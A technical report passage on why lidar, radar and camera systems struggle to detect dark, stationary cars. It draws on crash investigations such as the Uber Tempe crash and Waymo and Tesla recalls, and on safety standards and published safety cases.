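Radar has the most difficulty with stationary objects. It measures how fast an object is approaching, which makes a moving car easy to separate from its surroundings. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as the road, the guard rails and the signs. *DeepFusion* (Drews, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lists low resolution and errors in measured height among radar's limits. At 100 m, a stopped car and a sign 5.5 m above it differ by only about 3° in elevation, so a radar may be unable to tell which one it has detected.

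Some driver-assistance systems have avoided needless braking by ignoring stationary radar echoes, but this also makes them ignore stopped cars. A black car stopped at the end of a traffic queue is therefore a hard case for both lidar, because it is dark, and radar, because it is stationary. Radar with better height resolution should help.

Radar is also a poor basis for a gap check. *All-Weather sub-50-cm Radar-Inertial Positioning* (2020) notes that false echoes and sparse data make it harder to infer that a cell without a radar return is free.

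Cameras work well by day, when the sun lights the car and its surroundings. Even if the paint is almost black in the image, a detector can use the car's outline, its windows and the shadow beneath it. At night, the camera depends on the approaching vehicle's headlights to see an unlit car. The brightness of the car's paint in the image then rises with reflectance and falls with the square of the distance, as in the lidar's range law. Tail lamps make the car much easier to find, and reflectors help both the camera and the lidar. A single camera also has to estimate distance from the image, and the estimate becomes less accurate with distance.

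A thermal camera records the infrared light that objects give off because of their temperature. It works without headlights, and dark paint is no disadvantage. Warm tyres or an exhaust can make a recently driven car stand out at night, and a black car in the sun may become hotter than its surroundings. But a car that has been parked for hours can be close to the temperature of the road, which leaves little contrast. Bouferroum and colleagues mention ambient heat, rain and dirt on the lens as further weaknesses. Like an ordinary camera, a single thermal camera doesn't measure distance directly.

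### What combining sensors adds

Gupta and colleagues, whose separate scores for the lidar detector CenterPoint and the camera detector FCOS3D appeared earlier, also combined the two. They ran each detector on its own, pooled the boxes and deleted duplicates. They also tested MVP, a lidar detector that uses camera images to add extra points to the cloud. The table gives average precision for cars:

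| Detector | Up to 50 m | 50–80 m | 50–80 m, including visible cars without lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 94.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| FCOS3D (camera) | 72.1% | 45.9% | 35.2% |
| CenterPoint and FCOS3D | 94.9% | 57.2% | 45.2% |
| MVP (lidar and camera) | 95.9% | 70.6% | 55.2% |
| MVP and FCOS3D | 95.9% | 72.8% | 60.3% |

Beyond 50 m, adding the camera detector roughly doubled CenterPoint's score. It also raised MVP's score by 5.1 percentage points when cars without lidar points were included and by 2.2 when they were not. This fits the idea that a separate camera detector is most useful where the lidar returns no points.

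The camera's lead over the lidar depends on how much position error the test allows. Gupta and colleagues let the tolerance grow with distance, to 4 m at 50 m and 6.4 m at 80 m. With the usual nuScenes tolerances of 0.5 to 4 m, the lidar detector scored 19.2% beyond 50 m and the camera detector 11.9%. A planner that brakes for a car found only by the camera has to allow for this position error. On a wet road, with half a second of delay, subtracting 6.4 m from a distance of 80 m would reduce the permitted speed from 93 to 89 km/h.

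*DeepFusion* is an earlier design that includes radar. On recordings by the car-parts manufacturer Bosch, with cars up to 140 m away, it had these average precision scores:

| Sensors | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Camera | 12.0% |
| Radar | 21.5% |
| Camera and radar | 32.9% |
| Lidar | 72.3% |
| Lidar and camera | 77.1% |
| All three | 77.5% |

The scores date from 2022 and are a poor guide to current systems, but they illustrate a problem with judging a safety check by its average score. Although radar added only 0.4 percentage points to lidar and camera, it could still be worth fitting for dark cars. If dark paint causes lidar and camera together to miss very few cars, a radar that found all of those cars would barely change the average. Radar's value for dark cars therefore has to be measured in a test on dark cars.

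### How independent the sensors are

Cameras and lidar both need light to reflect from the car, and the HAZOP study described earlier linked dark objects to problems in both. By day, sunlight and a visible background help the camera, so its misses should overlap less with the lidar's. The worst case for both is an unlit black car at night. Radar and thermal cameras do not depend on paint in this way, but a cold car standing under a road sign could still be difficult for all four sensors.

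A camera may not help detect a car that the lidar misses, even when the image shows the car clearly. Many fusion networks use lidar points to work out where on the road each part of the image belongs, so if a car has no points, the network may be unable to place its image features. Drews and colleagues reduced this risk by using radar points, or positions estimated by the camera's own detector, to place the features instead.

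Training may create another dependence. A network trained on all the sensors together learns how much weight to give each one, and in most training data nearly every labelled car has lidar points. Suppose the camera data contains 100 car-like shapes without lidar points, of which 60 are real cars and the rest are posters, reflections and other errors. A network trained with correct labels should learn a confidence of about 60% for such shapes. If a filter has removed the labels of 50 of the real cars because they contain no points, the network will learn a confidence of about 10% and so largely disregard the camera, even though the camera is right in 60 of the 100 cases.

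This is an argument about how training works, not a measured result, and restoring the labels may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues added visible objects without lidar points to their training data and found little improvement. They think this is because these objects made up no more than 5% of the data.

A safer check is to train the camera or radar detector separately and compare its output with the lidar detector's afterwards. A car that only the camera finds then stays on the list of detected objects, whatever the lidar recorded. However, the vehicle also gets the false alarms of both detectors. It cannot remove them simply by requiring the detectors to agree, because that would also discard a black car that only the camera found.

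SlashGear's *These New Sensors Could Drastically Change How Self-Driving Car Tech Works* reports that Ouster and Hesai are developing lidars that also record colour, so one unit can serve as both lidar and camera. This should make it easier to match lidar points to camera pixels, but mud could block both sensors at once if they share a window. A manufacturer that wanted to check the lidar against a camera would still need a separate camera mounted elsewhere.

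Engineers can test how much a fused network depends on lidar by deleting points from recordings. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) provides such altered data, including scans with every point in front of the vehicle removed, which test whether the network still works when much of the lidar data is missing. With a black car, however, the rest of the lidar data looks normal, so nothing in it signals a fault to the network. To imitate that, engineers could remove the points from one clearly visible car at a time, leave the camera and radar data unchanged, and count how often the network still detects the car.

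## Crash investigations and reports from vehicles in service

Tests cover the situations and components that engineers thought to test. Crash investigators start from a real collision and can trace how the vehicle and the person at the wheel responded to one object, from the first sensor reading through the software to the brakes. They can also ask why a company designed its software as it did. But they cannot estimate a failure rate from a single crash, and they depend on data that the company recorded and agreed to share.

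### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with a Velodyne lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used a playback of the sensor data, supplied by Uber, to build a timeline for its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

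In the table, the NTSB's own figures give the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others follow from the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
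| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

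At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was in the Volvo's path, and only hard braking could have helped. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software did not brake for one second, to allow time to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

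The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked up only about a second before the crash. The Volvo hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Even without the one-second pause before braking, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h, because Uber's limits meant braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength and only 1.2 seconds remained. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast. In the same situation, these changes would have cut the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

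Predicting her path earlier would have helped much more. The Volvo, cruising at 72 km/h, needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's original limits. It was still 50 m away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so it could have stopped if the software had also recognised that she was crossing.

### An object that returned light

In the Tempe crash, the lidar registered the pedestrian at about 100 m at night even though she wore a dark coat and blue jeans, so she was not missing from the point cloud. In the camera recordings, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, starting with her white shoes. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the video suggests.

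The timeline does not include the number or position of the lidar returns. They could have come from her coat, jeans, shoes or the bicycle, so the crash provides little evidence about how well lidar detects dark clothing.

Suppose the lidar could not have detected her beyond 45 m, its range on black paint in the earlier examples. Software that used only the lidar and predicted her path correctly from the first scan that detected her would then have had 3 m, or about 0.15 seconds, to spare. The radar might have made up for this, since it detected her first.

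A hand-designed detector would probably also have detected the pedestrian in the Uber crash, but the check in *Perception Simplex* might not have braked for her. Its safety layer acts only when the mission layer fails to detect an obstacle, and Uber's software tracked her until the crash. The software predicted her path incorrectly, and comparing detected objects does not reveal that kind of error.

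A separate braking system was more promising. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radars could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's system. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

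The investigation also found that Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. A benchmark that scores detected boxes would not have revealed that the software discarded an object's history, or that Uber knew about these pedestrians and had not designed for them.

### Driver-assistance crashes without lidar

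Several well-known crashes involved Tesla cars using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Two cars drove into the sides of lorry trailers crossing the road, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the other in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In California in 2018, one car hit a parked fire engine in Culver City and another hit a crash attenuator (a cushioning barrier in front of a concrete divider) in Mountain View.

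These cars carried cameras and radar but no lidar. All four crashes happened before Tesla began moving to cameras alone, a change that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, dates to mid-2021 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

The crashes therefore provide no evidence about lidar and dark paint, but they do show that adding a camera and radar does not guarantee detection of a large obstacle, especially a stationary one. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of the Williston and Culver City crashes.

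### Robotaxis that hit stationary objects

Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, along with cameras and radar. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving these robotaxis, 17 of them crashes. Some of the robotaxis had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. The collisions with parked vehicles are the most relevant to dark cars, but using them as evidence would require knowing each parked vehicle's colour and how many lidar points it returned.

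Waymo's first recall after the investigation opened concerned a low-speed collision with a pole in an Arizona alley. According to Zonebourse's *Waymo rappelle 672 véhicules à conduite autonome après une collision en Arizona*, the company updated its maps and improved how the vehicles respond to poles and similar objects they have detected. This suggests that the main problem was how the vehicle responded to the pole, not a lack of lidar returns from it.

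The cause is less clear in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers software on 1,212 vehicles. These vehicles had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not say which caused each one. It entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause.

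A chain is hard for lidar to detect whatever its colour. At 30 m, a typical laser spot is about 3 cm wide, so a chain 1 cm thick reflects only part of the light, and some beams pass above or below it. But Waymo says a software update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. Software cannot recover returns the lidar never received, so the vehicles' sensors probably registered at least some of the barriers. The update may also have made better use of the cameras or maps.

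Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern other kinds of failure. In June, NHTSA acknowledged a recall of up to 3,871 units (*Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). The Straits Times reports two more recalls in November (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

One of the November recalls followed 11 cases in which robotaxis entered closed motorway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. None led to a collision. In eight of them, the vehicles had not correctly recognised lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

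The other recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The robotaxi recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the robotaxi drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software had not reliably retained the signal while the officer was out of view. The software in the Tempe crash had also discarded information it needed.

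A recall also does not prove that the remedy works. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its vehicles pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix on every affected vehicle. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

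### Tesla vehicles in reduced visibility

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives under the owner's supervision and now relies only on cameras. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026, when NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In its notice for the new stage, NHTSA estimates that about 3.2 million vehicles have FSD (NHTSA, 2026).

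The alleged defect is that FSD does not detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, or warns the driver too late. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's replies. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not give the colours of those vehicles or the distances at which FSD lost track of them.

These crashes reveal nothing about lidar returns, but a lidar system that overestimates its range in fog, as discussed earlier, has a similar problem.

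NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility also excludes many encounters with dark vehicles. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's 2 July letter to Tesla, limits the term to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. If FSD hit an unlit black car on a clear night, the crash might therefore fall outside the investigation.

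In the letter, NHTSA asks for much of what an outside analyst would want, including vehicle logs, video from the crashes and maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. It can request confidentiality for parts of its reply and submit a redacted public version, so the detection distances may never be published.

### Why a clean public record is weak evidence

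Neither the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash nor Waymo's report on collisions with chains and gates attributes a collision to weak lidar returns from a dark surface. This is only weak evidence that such collisions do not happen, partly because a company may not disclose the cause. If the cause is listed as "not reported", it could be a missing return, a low confidence score or a bad braking decision.

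Even the company may be unable to tell why the system missed a black car if it saved only the list of detected objects. That list looks the same whether the car returned no points or returned ten that the network scored too low to report. Engineers need the raw point cloud to tell these cases apart, preferably with a record of the pulses that did not come back.

Without such data, people may also blame the wrong part of the system. In the Tempe crash, the lidar data showed that the vehicle had registered the pedestrian more than three seconds before she became visible in the video. Someone who saw only the video could reasonably have concluded that she appeared too late for the sensors to help.

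Reports of some crashes reach the regulator late or not at all. Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash in the FSD investigation. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to under-report crashes during part of the period NHTSA examined.

Crash reports also leave out most misses that end harmlessly. A lidar may detect a black car 20 m later than a white one, and the vehicle may still stop in time. A camera or radar may detect the car, or a human driver may brake. The company could count these events in its own logs, but outsiders cannot. They also cannot apply the zero-failure bound, because they do not know how many dark cars the vehicles approached.

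When an automated vehicle hits a dark car, investigators could measure the reflectance of an undamaged panel of that car at the lidar's wavelength. They could then park the car or an identical one at the crash site and scan it with the same lidar from the distances in the automated vehicle's log. The number of lidar points on the car at distances where the automated vehicle could still have stopped would help them tell a sensor limit from a software fault.

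## How safety cases treat hard-to-see objects

A safety case has to state, before any crash, how dark a car the vehicle can handle and at what speed, and give the evidence for that claim. The standards give manufacturers good reason to do this, but the best-documented published examples cover rain, fog and glare and leave out how much light an object reflects.

### What the standards ask for

Car manufacturers use separate standards for systems that break and for systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers systems that break. Under this standard, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table. In it, a potentially fatal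 hazard that nobody can control gets the highest rating, D, if the situation is common, but only the lowest, A, if it is very rare. Less serious combinations are labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

A lidar can record nothing from a black car without malfunctioning, so this hazard falls under ISO 21448. Engineers cannot exempt it at the outset for being rare. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, they have to set an acceptance criterion for any hazard that can injure someone and that people cannot generally control.

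Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers often skip this analysis for components with a QM label. Their example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and has a QM label because the driver remains responsible. But if the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering, and the team rated the possible injuries as severe. A perception component that misses dark cars could get a QM label for the same reason.

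ISO 21448 also requires engineers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the vehicle as a whole. They can derive a performance target for the detector from that criterion. Patel and Jung point out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others. A manufacturer that has measured a low miss rate in ordinary traffic therefore still has to test dark cars.

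ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the range of inputs it may receive. Developers must also record the system's known weaknesses and the inputs for which they occur. Hawkins (2025) describes both requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI.

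For the lidar in the earlier examples, such a report could give a range of 71 m on a surface with 10% reflectance but only 45 m on one with 4%. The vehicle team could then lower the speed or add a sensor. But the developers can report this difference only if they have sorted their results by reflectance. If they have only an overall miss rate, they may not notice it.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case covering the whole product. The evidence in that safety case would include the detector's reported weaknesses.

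### A stop-sign detector without a reflectance requirement

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template argument, which breaks a claim into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence.

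They illustrate the method with a camera-based detector for stop signs. Hawkins uses the same example in the BSI guide, so the two documents are not independent evidence of what safety engineers usually consider.

In the example, the vehicle has to detect a stop sign early enough to stop comfortably, so the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames and place real ones within 1.2 m of their true position. Engineers then translate these requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

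A second requirement is that the detector keeps this score across a list of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The list omits the sign's reflectance, which is understandable because road authorities choose highly reflective materials for signs, and Paterson and colleagues offer only a simplified list. But a manufacturer that copied the list for a lidar car detector would test the detector in dark surroundings but not on dark cars.

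The form of the first requirement could also hide the problem. Suppose a manufacturer required its lidar detector to find cars in 95% of frames within 80 m. If the lidar can pick up black paint only within 45 m, the detector gets no data from a black car for the first 35 m of the approach, or 44% of the frames at constant speed. If one car in ten were this dark and the detector found the car in every other frame, it would score 95.6% and pass, despite never finding a dark car beyond 45 m.

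Adding reflectance to the list is easy, but four levels of it would raise the number of combinations to test from 1,728, for the existing six features, to 6,912. The example requires data for every viable combination. Its dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, and one image of each type in each of the existing 1,728 combinations would take about 74,000. Some combinations can't occur, but the dataset is still too small to cover the rest well.

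Hawkins describes using synthetic images to fill one such gap, a shortage of images with heavy rain. Synthetic data is riskier for dark cars. To turn a recording of a white car into one of a black car, engineers have to decide which lidar points to delete. That requires knowing how a black car appears to lidar, which is what they are trying to find out.

The example's treatment of fog is a better model. Engineers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the test images until the detector's score falls below 0.90, at a haze level of 0.5. Designers can restrict the vehicle to thinner fog once they have converted that level into metres of visibility, but neither document makes the conversion.

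A reflectance test could follow the same pattern without the conversion, because reflectance is a physical quantity. Engineers would test darker and darker cars until the detector failed, and the safety case would state the lowest reflectance at which the detector passed.

In the example, the camera software can also reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. This safeguard does not carry over to lidar, because a scan that is missing one black car looks like any other scan and would pass a general check of data quality.

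The AMLAS argument also assumes that the vehicle's safety engineers have correctly identified the requirements for the learned component. If their hazard analysis leaves out dark paint, the developers can complete all six stages without testing the component on it. The lidar hazard list by Zendel and colleagues would be a useful starting point for that analysis.

### A pedestrian detector that passed on average

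Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, so that they could publish a complete safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents that case, which uses AMLAS. They also released the software and test data, so outsiders can check the argument in unusual detail.

SMIRK first uses radar to look for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network rejects the detection if that part of the image differs too much from the training data. This check is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. If the detection also passes a few common-sense rules, the car brakes.

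SMIRK's operational design domain excludes poor visibility. The system drives on rural roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and meets at most one pedestrian at a time. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions to keep a complete safety case manageable.

Within this domain, the requirement that the network identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance with respect to the camera" comes close to covering dark objects. The simulator offered only eight pedestrian models, so the team could test this requirement on only a few outfits. The team set targets for pedestrians' gender and age in the dataset, but not for how light or dark their clothing was.

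The network's performance requirements also apply only to objects that the radar has detected. If the radar never reported a pedestrian, the car would not brake, yet the network would still meet its requirements. The tests were unlikely to reveal such missed detections because every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

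A lidar safety case could have the same gap. A requirement to detect "every car with at least five lidar points" is convenient for the team that trains the detector, but it excludes cars that return no points. The safety case should therefore name someone else to be responsible for those cars.

SMIRK's test results show how an overall limit can hide a weak spot. The limit allowed the system to miss pedestrians within 50 m in up to 7% of images. It missed them in 0.2% without the filter for unfamiliar images and in 3.2% with it. The independent test team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

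Nearly all the extra misses involved one pedestrian model, a male construction worker. The filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600. For the only woman in the test set, the number rose from 74 to 87.

According to the published counts, the filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. The worker appears in about 30,900 images within that range, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them, more than the 7% limit. This did not count as a failure because the limit applied to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues separately checked the children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%.

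The paper does not explain why the filter rejected the worker so often. The training data contained no construction workers, which is probably part of the reason, but it contained no children either.

The misses may have had little effect on braking. SMIRK braked in all 25 planned test scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the worker, and avoided a collision in 23. Still, a filter added to prevent needless braking had made the system worse at recognising one kind of person, and this was not visible in the overall figure. The uncertainty filters that Patel and Jung studied could likewise make a system worse at recognising dark cars.

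Borg and colleagues could accept some misses because SMIRK only assists a driver. They rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control, since the driver can brake, and needless braking as very hard to control. A manufacturer cannot apply the same balance between misses and false alarms to a vehicle without an attentive driver, because nobody would be there to brake for a missed pedestrian.

### A safety argument for dark cars

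The numbers from the earlier sections are enough to sketch an argument that none of these examples contains. Take the lidar that reaches 200 m on a surface with 80% reflectance, and assume a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road and a delay of half a second. The manufacturer's claim could be:

*In clear weather, at up to 50 km/h, on dry or wet roads, the vehicle stops in time for a stationary black car in its lane in at least 98% of approaches.*

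The vehicle needs about 26 m to stop from 50 km/h. The claim excludes fog, snow and ice, so the vehicle also has to detect when it has left its operational design domain. This detection can go wrong, as the hands-off example from Abbaspour and colleagues shows.

**Sensing.** The first part of the argument is that the lidar receives enough light from nearly every black car. If a car's effective reflectance, which accounts for tilted surfaces, is at least 4%, the lidar registers 99.9% of pulses at up to 35 m. To support this, the manufacturer would survey black cars in local traffic, measuring their reflectance at the lidar's wavelength and from several angles. If 368 randomly chosen black cars all reached 4%, the manufacturer could be 97.5% confident that fewer than 1% of black cars fall below it.

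Many cars may not reach 4% once angle and gloss are included. For a matt black panel tilted by 60°, the range falls to 25 m, slightly less than the stopping distance, and it could be shorter still for a glossy panel. If the survey found many cars below 4%, the manufacturer would have to lower the speed in the claim.

**Detection.** The learned detector then has to find the car between 35 m and 26 m away, a margin of 9 m, or about six scans at ten scans a second. The evidence would be 368 approaches to different black cars without a late detection, which again gives a limit of 1% with 97.5% confidence. The two limits add up to the 2% in the claim, with an overall confidence of at least 95%.

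A single set of approaches to randomly chosen black cars would test sensing and detection together and give a lower limit, but a manufacturer would struggle to bring a random sample of other people's cars to a test track. It can instead measure paint in a car park and reuse those measurements for a new lidar. It can also replay the recorded approaches through each new version of the detector, as long as the lidar stays the same.

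A 1% limit is still weak. A vehicle that came upon a stopped black car in its lane once a day could fail to detect the car in time three or four times a year without exceeding that limit. The true rate may be far lower, but 368 approaches are too few to show that.

A second perception channel could check the first and catch some of the remaining misses. If it used the same lidar, it would share the blind spot described earlier, so the safety case should credit it only with catching misses where the car returned some points. For cars that returned none, the safety case should rely on radar or a separately trained camera detector.

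The check's benefit is hard to measure. If the learned detector finds the car in all 368 approaches, the tests contain no misses for the check to catch. Engineers can switch off the learned detector and test the check alone, but this does not show how well the check handles the cars that the learned detector would miss. To measure that, they would first need to collect many real misses, for example by approaching the darkest cars from farther away or in light fog.

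**Stopping.** Finally, the vehicle has to brake once it has detected the car. Brake tests on wet roads can confirm the deceleration, and recordings from the vehicle's computer can confirm the delay before braking. The tests have to include the complete driving software, because it can ignore a correct detection or respond to it late. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel 14 m during a one-second pause like the one in Uber's software before the Tempe crash, which is more than the 9 m to spare.

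Worn tyres or a slippery patch could also reduce deceleration below 5 m/s². The manufacturer could test with worn tyres on poor surfaces to get a more conservative figure, then lower the speed to match.

AMLAS calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions after deployment. Here the manufacturer would have to repeat the paint survey periodically, since new paints and fashions could change how dark the cars on the road are.

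### What the remedies cost

If part of the safety case fails, the manufacturer can change the vehicle, its use or its data. It can also try to get other people's cars changed.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Longer journeys | Manufacturer |
| Narrower domain | Fewer usable hours and roads | Manufacturer and regulator |
| Better lidar or another sensor | Hardware and more false alarms | Manufacturer |
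| More data on dark cars | Test time and a supply of cars | Manufacturer |
| Reflective paint rule | New coatings and a long wait | Regulators and carmakers |

**A speed reduction** takes effect as soon as the manufacturer updates the software. The next table shows the stopping distance on a wet road and the lowest effective reflectance at which 99.9% of pulses would register at that distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Lowest reflectance |
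|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11 m | 0.4% |
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 2.2% |
| 70 km/h | 48 m | 7.3% |
| 95 km/h | 83 m | 22% |

At 30 km/h, the vehicle could stop for almost anything. At 95 km/h, it could stop only for cars that reflect more than five times as much light as black paint with 4% reflectance. Slowing from 95 to 50 km/h would increase the time for a 10 km journey from about 6 to 12 minutes. Slowing down would add little time in town, where traffic is already slow, but a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a motorway could be a hazard.

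A manufacturer can narrow the operating domain to exclude wet roads, fog or night driving, but this would not fully solve the problem. On a dry road, the vehicle would need 48 m to stop from 95 km/h, and black paint would still have to reflect 7.5% of the light for the lidar to detect it in time. Excluding wet roads would also keep the vehicle off the road on rainy days.

**Another sensor** allows higher speeds. To detect paint with 4% reflectivity reliably at 83 m, a lidar would need a range of about 470 m on a white surface, more than twice that of the one in the example. Radar might be a cheaper way to cover dark cars, but the manufacturer would have to show that the radar can pick out stationary ones. Retrofitting an existing fleet with new hardware may also be impractical.

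Collecting more data is relatively cheap. If each of the 368 approaches took 15 minutes, the tests would take 92 hours on a track, plus the work of finding the cars. Retraining on the recordings cannot extend the lidar's range, but the measurements would show whether the manufacturer needs one of the more expensive remedies.

**A paint rule** would help every vehicle with a lidar. With the reflective black coatings described earlier, cars could probably stay black. But regulators would have to persuade carmakers to change their paint to benefit other companies' sensors. If owners replaced one car in twenty each year, half the cars would still predate the rule after ten years.

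For a vehicle already in service, lowering the speed is the best first step, because the manufacturer can do it immediately and reverse it once better evidence is available. A new motorway vehicle would lose much of its purpose at a lower speed, so a better lidar or an independent sensor makes more sense.

### Can a good average excuse a weak condition?

Suppose a manufacturer knows that its vehicle detects dark cars late, but its overall crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Safety engineers could disagree about whether this is enough, and the principles behind ISO 21448 support both sides. Abbaspour and colleagues list four ways to justify an acceptance criterion, which in outline work like this:

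- The new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces (known by the French abbreviation GAMAB).
- Its safety benefits outweigh any new risks (positive risk balance).
- The manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system adds very little to any individual's risk of death (minimal endogenous mortality, or MEM).

The first two arguments favour judging automated vehicles by their average safety. If these vehicles cause fewer deaths overall, delaying them until they handle dark cars well would lead to more deaths. Human drivers also have trouble in some conditions, such as when they encounter an unlit black car at night.

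There is also a practical argument against making a manufacturer prove its detector separately in every condition. The manufacturer could never finish, because a critic could always divide the conditions further. Even the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example would need about 517,000 independent trials in total, all without a miss, to show a miss rate below 1% in each combination.

The last two principles are reasons to assess the weak condition separately. Under ALARP, a manufacturer must reduce a known risk if it can do so at reasonable cost, even if the average is good. Under MEM, who bears the risk matters.

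For example, suppose human drivers hit a stopped car 10 times in 100 million approaches, whatever its colour. Per 100 million approaches to each type, an automated vehicle hits ordinary cars 4 times and dark cars 20 times. If one car in ten is dark, its average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6, well below the human rate of 10. But people in dark cars face twice the risk they faced before, and they did not choose to take part in the deployment.

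The average would also rise to 7.2 in a city where one car in five is dark.

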